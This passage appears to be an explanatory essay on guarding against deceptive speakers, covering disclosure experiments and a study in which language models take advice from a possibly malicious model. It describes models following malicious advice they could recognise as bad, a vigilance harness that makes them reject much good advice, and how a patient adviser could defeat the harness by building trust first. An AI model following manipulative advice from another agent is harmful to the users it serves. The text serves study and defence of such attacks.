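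Alon and colleagues built a defence in which the receiver judges the series of offers as a whole. The receiver simulates each type of sender it knows and runs two checks. First, it compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. Repetitive offers shrink more than varied ones, so the receiver can tell when a supposedly random sender repeats itself too often. Second, it compares its total earnings with what each type would have paid.

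For example, a random sender that picks offers between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1 would offer a total of about 6 over 12 rounds. A sender that offers 0.5 once and 0.1 eleven times would offer only 1.6, a total so low that a random sender would almost never produce it. If no type the receiver knows passes both checks, it rejects every further offer without needing to work out what the sender is trying to do. Neither player then earns anything more.

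The sender in the simulations can predict when the checks will fail, so from the beginning the threat of refusal leads it to vary its offers more and make some of them higher. With one choice of settings, this reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still pretends to be random, but it gains less from doing so. It could still betray the receiver in the last round, because the receiver has nothing left to refuse.

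If the settings make the checks too strict, the receiver also breaks off dealings with innocent senders that really are random, and both sides lose the money they could have shared. Alon and colleagues liken this to paranoia. In their earlier simulation, a receiver became needlessly suspicious because it reasoned too deeply about other minds. Here, overly strict checks produce the same suspicion in a receiver that hardly reasons about other minds at all.

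### Making speakers disclose their interests

The most familiar defence is to make experts declare their conflicts of interest so that listeners can discount the advice, but this can leave listeners worse off. In an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants earned more for accurately guessing the value of a jar of coins. Their advisers had better information, but in some groups earned more when the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not. The guessers discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced the guessers'.

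Advisers seem to exaggerate for two reasons. They may try to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply, as the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model would. They may also feel that it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in follow-up experiments. People judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration was more mixed, since a smaller group of advisers expected listeners to be suspicious and toned down their advice as a result.

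Disclosing an adviser's interest may not protect a listener, even if it makes the listener distrust the adviser. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice that offered different prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, but some advisers would win a prize only if the person chose the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of people followed the advice if the adviser had not disclosed this interest, and 81% did if the adviser had.

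The people who read the disclosure trusted the advice less, as premise 1 predicts, but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt or that they themselves were unwilling to help. Their decisions still did not improve, even though they discounted the advice.

How people learn of the interest therefore matters. They followed the bad advice much less often if someone else told them about the conflict without the adviser knowing. Having time to think and choosing in private also helped. A second adviser without a conflict helped only if both advisers spoke at the same time, listeners knew which of them had the conflict, and the biased advice was clearly biased.

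Later experiments give mixed evidence on how serious the problem is. Some suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms can prevent the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain co-wrote the original study, so this reply is not independent.

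The warnings about ChatGPT's political bias avoided both problems. ChatGPT had no access to them, so it could not exaggerate in response, and participants had little reason to worry about insulting it. This may be why the warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, while disclosure by human advisers backfired. The difference also suggests that exposing a covert campaign could work better than asking its operators to declare themselves, which they would not do.

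Loewenstein and colleagues warn that disclosure should not replace efforts to remove conflicts of interest. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which honesty is the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders gain nothing by misstating what the item is worth to them, so the seller doesn't need to detect lies about it. But such rules work only if their assumptions about what people want and know are correct, and a listener can rarely set the rules of an ordinary conversation.

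### Language models as wary listeners

Language agents increasingly have to judge advice themselves. Robinson and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which models adjusted well to speakers' incentives in controlled tests but less well in realistic material such as online advertising. Robinson and colleagues also used realistic tasks, in which one model received suggestions from another. It had to find a safe download among real websites, pick the best deal from real listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw.

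Without advice, the six models solved 67% to 74% of the tasks, and helpful advice raised the average to 91%. The models tended to follow malicious advice that they could tell was bad. The researchers attribute this to naive trust and suspect that training models to satisfy users is partly responsible, but they did not test that suspicion.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a sentence in the instructions warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The second, called a vigilance harness, keeps the adviser's words away from the decision. The model first identifies the action the adviser recommends. In a separate query that omits the adviser's message, it rates that action from −1 to 1. In a third query, it chooses its own action. If the two actions differ, the harness follows the adviser only if its trust in the adviser exceeds its estimate of the model's competence.

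Trust starts at 0.5. With the researchers' settings, a first rating of *v* changes it to

0.5 + 0.25 × *v* × |*v*|.

Advice rated −0.5 lowers trust to 0.44, and advice rated 0.6 raises it to 0.59. If the model's competence is 0.7, the harness ignores the adviser in both cases. At first, it will follow only advice rated about 0.9 or higher.

This strictness helps against malicious advisers but makes listeners reject a lot of good advice. The table shows how each remedy changed the success rate, in percentage points, compared with the same advice without a remedy.

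| Remedy | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the instructions | +18.1 | −15.6 |
| Vigilance harness | +36.4 | −17.2 |

On these averages, the harness is worth using if more than about 32% of advisers are malicious, and the warning is worth using if more than about 46% are. Those figures treat every failure as equally bad. If installing a virus is much worse than missing a bargain, both are worth using at lower percentages.

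The harness estimates an adviser's intentions only from the quality of its advice, so it cannot distinguish an ignorant adviser from a malicious one. A patient adviser could also exploit it by giving good advice first. If that advice had raised trust to 0.95, a recommendation rated −0.5 would lower trust only to 0.93, and the harness would still follow the recommendation. This is the reputation-building strategy from Sobel's theory of credibility. The malicious advisers in these experiments had instructions to mislead and did not build up trust first.

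### What suspicion costs honest speakers

A listener who judges speakers by their interests will also doubt honest people who gain from being believed. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, patients who believe that physicians accept gifts from drug companies trust doctors less. In a role-playing study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people heard a doctor recommend a treatment. Those who also heard that the doctor would profit from it trusted him less and were less inclined to consult him again, although both groups heard the same advice, and it might have been right.

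The Diplomacy detector misses most lies, but it rarely flags honest players, so a player could reasonably pause whenever it flags a message. If a detector flagged nearly half of all messages, players would soon ignore it or distrust everyone. Wongkamjan and colleagues intend theirs to make players question an offer rather than automatically reject it, though they have not tested it in live games.

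Suspicion based only on a speaker's interest can even help a liar. In the earlier Diplomacy example, a suspicious Germany treats any Austrian warning about Russia as a plea for help, so it leaves its army where it is even if Russia is about to attack. But it would move the army in response to a false warning about France, because Austria seems to have no reason to invent one.
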